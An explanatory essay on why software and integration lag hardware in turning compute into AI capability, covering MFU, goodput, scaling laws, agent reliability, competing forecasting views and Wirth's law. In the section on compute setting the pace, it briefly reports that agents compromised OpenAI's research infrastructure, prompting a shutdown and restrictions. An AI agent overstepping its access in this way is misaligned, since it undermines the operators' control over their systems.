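# When software and integration lag hardware in turning compute into AI capability

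## From peak chip speed to finished work

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chip makers list a peak speed on every data sheet. Forecasters extrapolate from how much compute developers buy, and some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a stated amount. But the people who pay for the chips want finished work, such as a working program or a sound analysis.

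Eight links connect the chips to the finished work: the peak speed of the chips, the share of that speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic, the share of time the cluster spends on useful training steps, the efficiency of the training method, the resulting model, the agent that engineers build on it, the share of tasks the agent completes, and the share of its results that people accept. People who argue that software lags behind hardware usually mean one of these links, but not always the same one.

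### Keeping the chips busy

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, since a chip processes 4-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, and on what the maker counts. NVIDIA gives 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 chips at 16 bits, but that figure assumes sparse matrices, in which the hardware can skip a share of zeros. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, so *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) halves the figure, then divides by 72 to get 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

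Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model itself requires. Chowdhery and colleagues at Google set out the calculation in 2022 for the language model PaLM, and later work such as *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows it. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the simplest version is

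$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times 6N}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip}}$$

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and a token is a word or a fragment of one.

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two of the same size, which adds 4 FLOP. One gives the correction for that layer's parameters, and the other gives the signal used to correct the layer before it. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the full derivation. A model that is only answering questions skips the backward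 pass, so it needs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Multiplying 6N by the number of training tokens D gives the usual estimate of a whole run's compute, C ≈ 6ND, which the research group EleutherAI calls the basic equation for training compute.

The formula leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Whether that matters depends on the model. Attention makes up 22% of the count for the model of about eight billion parameters in *Format-Aware Fusion*, reading sequences of 8,192 tokens, but it made up only about 2% for Beam, a model from the company Reflection, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts, so N should be the 23.4 billion parameters that work on any one token, not the total of 501.3 billion. Using the total would inflate MFU by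 a factor of about 21.

The developer who runs the training job measures MFU, using only a timer and a description of the model. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that the calculation uses no counter inside the chip. MFU can therefore be low while a monitoring screen shows every chip as busy, because a chip waiting for data from memory counts as in use.

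MFU describes a job while it runs. Goodput is the share of allocated cluster time spent on training steps that count, which Reflection's engineers define as steps that survive in the final training history. When a machine fails, the job stops while software finds the fault and assigns new machines, and training then restarts from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Goodput excludes this downtime and the time spent on steps between the checkpoint and the crash, which the cluster has to repeat. The division between goodput and MFU is partly a convention. Beam's training took a while to regain full speed after a restart, and the engineers counted this slowdown against MFU rather than goodput. For their pretraining run, they reported an average MFU of 18% and a goodput of 77%.

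Other papers use related terms. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) measures an "effective training time ratio", which also counts time spent queueing for machines as lost. In work on serving models to users, goodput has a different meaning. *MARS* (2026) uses it for the number of tasks per unit of time that a system finishes within a set multiple of the time each would take on its own.

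*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues at Google, 2025) splits the productivity of the company's AI chips into three factors. Scheduling goodput is how often a job has all the chips it needs (a job that needs a thousand cannot start with 999). Runtime goodput is how often a job that has its chips is making progress, and program goodput is how close that progress comes to the ideal speed. Multiplying the three gives the fleet's productivity, so a good score on one factor cannot hide a bad score on another.

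### Method, model and agent

A cluster that runs perfectly can still train a poor model, because the result also depends on the training method. A method is more compute-efficient if it needs less compute to reach a given level of performance.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a compressor. The two are mathematically equivalent, since a good predictor can be used to store a text in fewer bits. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. ("Loss" is a statistical term here and does not refer to lost compute.) It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a model that gave every correct token a probability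 of 1 would score zero. Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale, where a score of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone predicting a fair coin toss.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the things Anthropic's models learn at this stage. Reinforcement learning can take as much hardware as pretraining, or more. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips for 22 days, then used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning and generated more than 100 million attempts. Roughly four in five of the chips used for reinforcement learning generated attempts and the rest updated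 the model, so the MFU of the chips that update the model describes only a small part of the cluster.

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to many training runs, that predicts pretraining loss from the amount of compute (or of parameters and data). The usual form is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and b come from the fit. Suppose b is 0.05, a made-up value. Then ten times the compute removes 11% of whatever loss remains above E, and the next tenfold removes 11% of what is left after that. The curve holds for one training method. A better method shifts it, so that the developer reaches the same loss with less compute, and the size of the shift is the gain in compute efficiency.

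Measuring that gain is harder than measuring MFU, because it requires training models with both the old method and the new one and comparing them. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because losses on different datasets aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI instead analyzes statistically how capability and training compute have moved together across leading models. Neither approach yields a number that holds everywhere. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a technique might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵, so small experiments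 would miss most of its value.

A trained model takes in text and produces text. To get work out of it, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, some memory, and a loop for acting, checking the result and acting again. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. A coding agent opens files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Independent evaluators and benchmark builders measure how many tasks agents complete. The evaluator METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it.

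Acceptance is a separate measurement, made by whoever receives the work, such as the maintainer of a program who merges a change or sends it back. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a group of agents can produce more work while each accepted result becomes more expensive. In an invented example, 100 attempts cost $800 and people accept 80 of them, so each accepted result costs $10. If 200 attempts cost $1,600 and people accept 120, each accepted result costs more than $13.

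### An example with made-up numbers

In this example, a developer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 100 days and trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters. All values in the example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Link | Value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for 100 days | 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| MFU | 40% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Goodput | 80% | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
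| Compute efficiency | twice that of an older method | equal to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the older method |
| Model and agent | one of each | 1,000 tasks to attempt |
| Success | 60% | 600 completed tasks |
| Acceptance | 70% | 420 accepted results |

An MFU of 40% and goodput of 80% together leave 32% of the compute the developer paid for. The cluster processes about 6.7 million tokens per second while it runs (6.7 million × 6 × 100 billion is 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 40% of peak). Over 80 productive days that comes to 46 trillion tokens, compared with 144 trillion if it ran at peak for all 100 days. Because the two rates multiply, raising MFU by ten points, from 40% to 50%, adds a quarter to the useful compute, while raising goodput by ten points adds an eighth.

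The last two rows, success and acceptance, multiply with each other in the same way, and 60% of 70% is 42%. Multiplying 32% by 42% would give a meaningless result, because the two percentages measure different things. Everything down to compute efficiency is in FLOP or can be converted into FLOP, while success and acceptance are in tasks, and no fixed ratio converts FLOP into tasks. If MFU fell by half, for example, the 420 accepted results would not become 210. The developer would train on half as many tokens and the pretraining loss would end up a little higher, but it would take an experiment to find out how many fewer tasks the agent then completed.

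Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes largely to reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models improved a great deal. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but the resulting gains don't show up in pretraining loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the size of the effect for reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a constant pretraining loss, their score on Epoch AI's capability index still rose about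 half as fast as that of the best such models (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the figure can be safely applied to the leading companies' closed models.

### Three kinds of lag

"Software lags hardware" can describe a constant loss. If every cluster runs at 40% MFU, regardless of its size or age, 60% of peak speed is always lost, but twice the chips still give twice the useful compute. Such a loss makes AI more expensive but doesn't change how fast useful compute grows.

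The share of compute lost can also grow with scale, so that doubling the chips less than doubles the useful compute. Chip failures can have this effect. If each chip breaks down once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a breakdown every three and a half minutes, and one of 2.4 million has one every 13 seconds. Google researchers simulated this case in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). With a conventional design, in which all chips work in step but the job can continue with fewer of them after a failure, goodput fell from 88% at the smaller size to 40% at the larger, so 16 times the chips did about seven times the useful work. When the researchers split the chips into 16 groups that train independently and merge their results periodically, goodput fell only from 99% to 86%. The cluster sizes are hypothetical, but the comparison shows that the growth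 in losses depends on the software as well as the failure rate.

The lag can also be a delay, with months passing before anyone uses new hardware well. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the company Lablup, describes the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's B200 chips soon after their release. At first some programs would not compile, because Triton, a widely used tool for writing chip code, did not yet support the version of NVIDIA's software that the work needed. Throughput (presumably per chip) also fell by 22%, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, as the job grew from 16 machines to 60. To recover it, the engineers had to change how the model was spread across the machines. Until they did, an outsider could not have told whether the loss was permanent.

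Unlike a constant loss, a delay lets unused capacity build up. Forecasters call this stock of idle compute or untapped model ability an overhang, and the gains can arrive all at once when the software catches up. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) proposes this as the default explanation for a sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, without claiming to know that it is what happened. In this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and used compute it already had. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A released overhang would produce this kind of break in the trend, but so would a lasting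 speed-up in research.

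## Four views of what limits usable capability

Forecasters disagree about which step between chips and finished work is the bottleneck. Some think it is the supply of compute. Others think it is the engineering that turns chips into useful arithmetic, and still others think it is the slow work of making agents dependable and fitting them into organizations. A more recent group thinks the engineering limits are real but temporary, because AI has begun to do the engineering.

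### Compute sets the pace

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the classic case for compute in his two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin". The cost of computation had fallen exponentially for decades, yet researchers planned each project as if their compute would stay fixed. Under that assumption, almost the only way to improve a program is to build more human knowledge into it. But far more compute becomes available within a few years, and methods that can use it then outperform those that rely on built-in knowledge.

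Sutton finds the same pattern in several fields. Building human knowledge into a program helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, search and learning at scale. Built-in knowledge can even do harm, because it complicates a program in ways that make extra compute harder to use. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers eventually replaced their hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks.

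Sutton was writing about research methods, so applying his lesson to the software lag takes two further arguments. One is that some improvements in method only help in large training runs, so the compute has to come first even when the method gets the credit. The other is that developers will fix waste once it is large enough to be worth fixing. If a developer spends $1 billion on chip time and runs at 40% MFU, raising that to 50% is worth another $250 million of compute, which would pay for a great many engineers.

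OpenAI's experience in August 2026 fits this account. The company restricted its Astra models to more secure computing environments, and the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), chip use by other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If researchers can find new work for idle chips within a week, they were probably short of chips before. But a few weeks earlier, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a software service that training depended on and brought it back with heavy restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning then fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, though a deliberate two-week pause caused part of that fall.

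Sutton's essay also allows for a lag. Sutton writes that researchers wasted their time on built-in knowledge because massive computation eventually became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". He doesn't address how long it takes to find the means. A forecast for the next three years depends on that delay, though it hardly matters over 70 years.

### Systems engineering sets the pace

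Sutton's argument relies on computation getting steadily cheaper, but in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) expect the main cause of this to run out. For more than 50 years, computers got faster mostly because manufacturers made transistors smaller, and that process is nearing its limits. Further gains will have to come from what they call the Top of the computing stack, which consists of software, algorithms and hardware design. (The Bottom is semiconductor physics and manufacturing.) They include hardware design as well as software because a chip poorly suited to its task wastes transistors, much as a clumsy program wastes instructions.

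"There's Plenty of Room at the Top" describes how much speed better software can add. In its best-known example, careful programming makes a matrix multiplication run tens of thousands of times faster. The paper is about computing in general, but its argument also applies to AI, because developers buy chips faster than they learn to use them. Multiplying the MFU and goodput that Reflection reported for Beam's pretraining gives about 14% of peak. Each new generation of chips also makes some of the old tuning obsolete, as Lablup's engineers found when their programs would not compile for the B200. A developer who buys every generation at launch may never finish learning to use one before the next arrives.

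Leiserson and colleagues predict that gains from the Top will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Smaller transistors sped up almost every program without any effort from its author, whereas engineers have to find each gain at the Top separately, and it may not help other programs. They see the best prospects in big system components, where one organization can redesign a large piece of software or hardware and keep the benefit. A company that writes its own training software and runs it on thousands of chips seems well placed to make such gains.

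Part of the reserve also has a ceiling. A cluster running at 40% MFU can reach at most 100%, so perfect engineering would multiply its useful compute by 2.5. A developer whose compute triples every year (an invented rate) gains more than that from one year of purchases. Better training algorithms have no such ceiling. The systems engineers' case therefore looks much stronger to someone who counts those algorithms as software than to someone who counts only the speed of the cluster.

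### Reliability and integration set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, focus mainly on what happens after a model exists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to be transformative but to take decades. In a restatement for their newsletter of the same name, they argue that impact will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis.

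They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages, each of which moves at its own pace. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws adapt. Reliability belongs to the product stage, because a product has to do a task every day and not just once. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* that reliability has improved much more slowly than average success. Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it takes collective action. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

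Slow learning by users is easier to document. Hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose automatically between quick and slow answers. The example confirms that model ability can go unused for a long time, but it only partly supports slow learning as the explanation, because a single product change put a good part of that ability to use without users having to learn anything.

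In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguished between how many people use AI and how much they use it. Early in its adoption, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The slides give a resulting gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which corresponds to AI making each of those hours 25% more productive. Even beyond that early phase, a tool that people use for 2% of their hours can't change total output much, however good it is.

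The same slides contain a stronger claim, that slow adoption also slows invention. Developers have already used the text on the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing, which it can only do where people deploy it. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. If the argument holds generally, integration limits the models themselves as well as their use. The argument seems weakest for tasks that a computer can simulate and score; Reflection's model, for example, needed no customers for its reinforcement learning.

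AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* uses programming to argue that a better model wouldn't remove the later limits. A software team decides what to build, builds it, and delivers it, which includes checking the result and taking responsibility for it. AI has greatly shortened the building step. Deciding still requires understanding users, markets and the company's priorities. Once a team can delegate a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so the valuable decisions move to a higher level. Delivery requires someone who is accountable. Narayanan and Kapoor want law and professional norms to preserve that requirement, so their thesis is part prediction and part advice. If companies began to ship agents' code without review, the prediction would be wrong, but the advice could still be good.

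### Why electric factories gained little at first

Historical support for this view comes mostly from the economist Paul David, who wanted to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Inventors had working light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to History News Network's retelling of his argument, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

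A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove its machines through shafts and belts, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Certain machines had to be close to the engine, so owners built the factory on several floors around it, and work moved in whatever order the shafts allowed. When an owner replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, the building, layout and order of work stayed the same.

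The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, a design called unit drive that spread in the 1920s. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) identifies several savings. Without heavy overhead shafts, factory buildings could be lighter and cheaper, and they no longer needed several floors. Managers could arrange the machines in production order and rearrange them later. Workers could service one section without stopping the rest.

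Engineers understood most of this by 1900, but switching to electricity meant scrapping steam-powered plants that still worked, so it was rational to delay. The best electric factories appeared first in industries with booming demand, such as tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment, where firms had to build new plants anyway.

Steam itself had been slow to raise economic growth. Its contribution came only after 1830, according to research by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that the IMF (2025) describes in its magazine. One cause was the need to reorganize production by moving workers into factories. The other was that a small industry adds little to total output even when it grows quickly. If an industry makes up 2% of the economy and grows by a tenth, total output rises by only 0.2%.

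Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors call this pattern the productivity J-curve and explain it as an effect of accounting. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units a year, and their firm assigns ten of them to redesigning its processes around a new technology. Output falls to 900 units, so measured productivity drops from 10 units per worker to 9. The firm has gained a better way of working, but statisticians rarely count that as output. Later the 100 workers make 1,200 units a year, and measured productivity rises to 12. Plotted over time, the dip and the rise look like a J.

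Weak early results fit the J-curve, but they also fit a technology that isn't very useful. The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* makes this argument about software developers, who have already spent a lot of time integrating AI. In a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, Demirer, Yang and Musolff found that agents raised the number of product releases by only 30%, far less than they raised coding activity. The essay accepts that reorganization explains part of the shortfall but attributes much of the rest to unreliable models. If errors are the obstacle, a more reliable agent would help at once, whereas in David's account a better motor would not have helped a factory with the wrong layout.

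The physical part of the analogy also may not carry over. Factory buildings last for decades, while a firm can change its software or review process in weeks, and a start-up has no old systems or processes to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor's air traffic control example suggests that institutions can be as durable as buildings, but it comes from a public monopoly where errors can kill people.

### Agents close the software gap themselves

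AI companies have begun to report that their models do much of the engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's employees began copying short pieces of code from a chatbot into a text editor in 2023, and that agents began writing and editing code on their own, sometimes whole files, in 2025. If agents can also tune kernels, find broken machines and build scaffolds, the shortage of skilled engineers that keeps chips underused should ease as the models improve.

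OpenAI's report contains some evidence on this kind of work. Employees say agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help also fell. This evidence is indirect, since a drop in requests for help doesn't measure how much more useful arithmetic the clusters do, but it comes from the part of the work where systems engineers say the losses arise.

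The gains vary widely by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up estimated agents' unaided success at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the new bottlenecks. It also names compute as a limit that may matter more as the others ease, so it partly agrees with Sutton.

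Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the feedback loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. With a fixed stock of compute, the loop accelerates only if the three stages together are strong enough. After METR's November 2026 report, Davidson considers the first stage much stronger than before and the third a little stronger.

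The second stage is where compute comes back in, because researchers need it to run experiments. On the strictest view, effort equals whichever is scarcer, labour or compute, and extra labour adds nothing once compute is short. Davidson thinks the evidence rules this out, since more labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress while growth in compute did not accelerate. But a milder bottleneck could still lie ahead. An invented formula makes the point:

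$$E = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.75}{L} + \dfrac{0.25}{C}}$$

Here E is research effort, L is labour and C is compute, each set to 1 at the start. If compute stays at 1, tripling labour doubles effort, but ten times the labour gives only 3.1 times the effort, and no amount of labour gives more than 4 times the starting effort. Someone who had seen only the first doubling of effort could not tell whether there was a ceiling.

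Davidson's second doubt is that many of the best algorithms may work only at large scale. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of compute would run out of things to discover, however many agents they had. METR saw no foreseeable bottlenecks, which Davidson counts as evidence against this, but Davidson concludes overall that it "could go either way". Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even if it doesn't accelerate further.

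### Which claims fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from people explaining different things. Sutton explains which research methods win over decades, and Leiserson and colleagues explain where faster computing will come from. Narayanan and Kapoor explain when the effects reach the economy, and Davidson asks how fast research can go with a fixed amount of compute. It is quite possible that the most capable models come from the largest training runs, that those runs waste most of the hardware's peak speed, that agents are steadily reducing the waste, and that hospitals still take 15 years to reorganize around the results.

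Narayanan and Kapoor would resist some of this mixing. They regard their position as a complete worldview, opposed to the expectation of imminent superintelligence, and *AI as Normal Technology* warns that combining parts of each can produce an inconsistent hodgepodge. They answer the idea of AI improving itself by arguing that the limits on building and deploying powerful systems lie outside those systems, so a better technical design can't remove them. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, now says the framework is correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

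That reply seems much stronger for the wider economy than for an AI laboratory. A laboratory that uses agents to repair its own training software does not have to persuade a buyer or reform an old institution, and it can see within hours whether the repair worked. The software gap could therefore close quickly inside AI companies while staying open almost everywhere else.

Other conflicts are harder to resolve. If Sutton's lesson applies to agents, general methods will replace the checks and special-purpose scaffolds that engineers now build to make agents dependable, just as they replaced hand-coded chess knowledge. Rabanser and colleagues call it the "gazillion-dollar question" whether general methods such as reinforcement learning will improve agents across the board or each aspect of reliability will need its own painstaking work. And if research depends on experiments as heavily as the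 compute camp believes, a laboratory with many agents will have most of them idle for lack of chips.

### Four questions that would separate the views

1. How much speed does software give away? The most telling observation would be MFU and goodput from the same developers over several generations of chips and sizes of cluster. If the useful share of peak speed holds steady as clusters grow, the supply of chips sets the pace. If the share keeps falling and recovers only after long engineering work, systems engineering sets the pace.

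2. How much progress comes from better methods? Researchers would need to compare old and new methods at several scales. An advantage that is just as large in small runs would show that ideas can advance without bigger clusters. If it appears only in the largest runs, most of the credit returns to compute, and Davidson's feedback loop gets weaker.

3. Does reliability follow capability? Evaluators can give successive models the same tasks many times, with reworded instructions and deliberate faults, and see whether unpredictable failures decline without work aimed at them. Tidy benchmarks won't settle it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* ranks the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI, and describes attempts to measure it that include a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers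 and government paperwork.

4. Does agents' work get used? Here the thing to watch is whether accepted and released work catches up with the amount that agents produce, and what changed just before it did. If releases jump when a better model arrives and the organization stays the same, unreliability was the obstacle. If they rise only in firms that have reorganized, with the same models available to everyone, David's factories are the right comparison.

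## Wirth's law and the cost of abstraction

Programmers have complained for decades that software wastes the speed of the hardware it runs on. The best-known version is Wirth's law: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." The Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth quoted it in a 1995 essay, *A Plea for Lean Software*, and credited it to Martin Reiser. Reiser had written in the preface to a 1991 book that software outgrows hardware "in size and sluggishness".

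Most of Wirth's evidence is about program size. Around 1970 an interactive text editor fitted into 8,000 bytes, and a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, fitted into 32 kilobytes. By 1995 editors needed 100 times as much memory, although they still did little more than insert, delete and move text. Wirth blamed vendors who adopt almost any feature users want, and designs in which every customer pays for all the features. He blamed time pressure most, because a simple design takes several rounds of rethinking and the first vendor to reach the market usually wins.

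To show that software could be smaller, Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht built a complete system called Oberon between 1986 and 1989. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. They kept it small partly by leaving pictures and icons out of the basic system. But they relied heavily on abstraction, meaning software layers that hide the detail below them. Wirth objected to needless features and haste, not to layers themselves. He thought a strict programming language was the main reason they finished the system so quickly, and he criticized the popular language C for offering too little of this kind of structure.

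Several other adages make a similar point. "What Andy giveth, Bill taketh away" was a 1990s conference joke about Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, and Bill Gates of Microsoft. James Larus's *Spending Moore's Dividend* (2008) adds two from Microsoft colleagues. Nathan Myhrvold called software a gas because it expands until the hardware stops it. He didn't mean this only as a complaint, since new software that needs more computing power also leads people to buy new computers, and their purchases pay for faster chips. Todd Proebsting's law says that advances in compilers double the speed of programs about every 18 years, or 4% a year, at a time when processors were gaining 40% to 50% a year.

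### What the extra speed bought

Larus examined how software had used the gains in computing speed. Over a decade, the best scores on a standard set of integer benchmarks rose 52-fold. Benchmark programs change little from year to year, so this increase mostly reflects better hardware. To see how much new software required, Larus looked at the computer Microsoft recommended for each version of Windows. The recommended processor speed and memory grew about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, and the recommended disk space grew faster. The number of lines of code in Windows grew much more slowly.

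These figures fit Myhrvold's gas better than Wirth's law. Software that fills each new machine uses up the hardware gains without getting slower, whereas under Wirth's law it would get slower. The recommended specifications were also negotiated between Microsoft's developers, who wanted to raise them, and its marketers, who wanted to keep them low. Stronger evidence for Wirth's law would be the same task taking longer on newer computers. In 2008 Randall Kennedy of InfoWorld reported that Office 2007 on a typical 2007 computer ran at half the speed of Office 2000 on a computer from 2000. Larus considered the test behind such comparisons too opaque to interpret. In 2017 the programmer Dan Luu filmed many computers to measure the delay between a key press and the letter appearing on the screen, and an Apple IIe from 1983 had the shortest delay.

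If Windows' hardware requirements grew faster than its code, each line must have set off more work. Larus gives an extreme example from a business application that IBM used as a benchmark, in which converting a date from one format to another took 268 calls to other pieces of code and created 70 temporary objects. The extra work came from stacking general-purpose components, each of which handles many cases that this program never needed.

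Other slowdowns came from improvements that users could see. A later version of *Spending Moore's Dividend* examines why the Windows print spooler, the program that queues documents for the printer, did not run 50 times faster than it had in 1995. A Microsoft developer estimated that new functions, mainly security and notifications, had slowed it by a factor of 1.5 to 4. Better color and text handling in the printer drivers slowed it by another factor of 2. A page image had grown from 1 megabyte to 96, because printers had twice the resolution in each direction and used 24 bits per dot instead of one. Memory had also improved more slowly than processors.

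Larus used a program that only displays "Hello World" to measure separately how much computation a language and a feature add. In a plain text window, the version in the newer language C# took 1.5 times as much computation as the one in C++. A pop-up box took 20.7 times as much as plain text in C++, and 30.6 times as much in C#. In this small test, the graphical interface added far more computation than the newer language did.

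Larus replies to Wirth that software gave up speed in exchange for features, safety and programmers' time. Larger programs cost more to develop, and high-level languages and ready-made libraries reduce that cost by "sacrificing runtime performance for reduced development effort". Some of the safety slowed programs only slightly. In an experimental operating system, checking every memory access for common errors took about 4.5% of running time. Larus doesn't deny that there was waste. Developers stop tuning once a program runs acceptably on the target machine, even if more work would halve the computing resources it needs, so each release uses up any spare speed.

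Nobody knows how much of the extra resource use was waste and how much was worthwhile. Larus calls his explanations hypotheses, because no one had measured resource use systematically as the software changed. Safety has also become harder to cite in defense of large programs. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* revives Wirth's case on security grounds, since developers often don't know what code they are shipping. In one of its examples, a security product relied on an outside library that would execute code hidden in the Excel sheets it was scanning.

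### A matrix multiplication, from six hours to 0.39 seconds

An example from an MIT course shows how much slower convenient code can be. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Chen (2025) multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a server with 18 processor cores. Each of the 16.8 million entries in the result needs 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, so the total is 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion FLOP. The server's peak is 836 billion FLOP/s, so a program running at that peak would take about a sixth of a second.

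| Version | Seconds | Gain over the previous version | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 0.0008% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler told to optimize | 55 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Recursive blocks | 1.30 | 2.3× | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
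| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |

Python is slow here because, for each of 69 billion inner steps, its interpreter reads the statement, determines what operation it specifies, performs it and updates its state. Java translates frequently run code into machine instructions while the program is running, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program beforehand.

Changing the order of the loops affects the running time but not the arithmetic. The slowest order took 17 times as long as the fastest. A processor fetches data from main memory in blocks of neighboring numbers and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast memory called a cache. An innermost loop that moves along the rows of a matrix uses every number in a block, while one that moves down a column needs a new block for each number. The better order cut the share of memory accesses that missed the largest cache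 from 7.7% to 1%.

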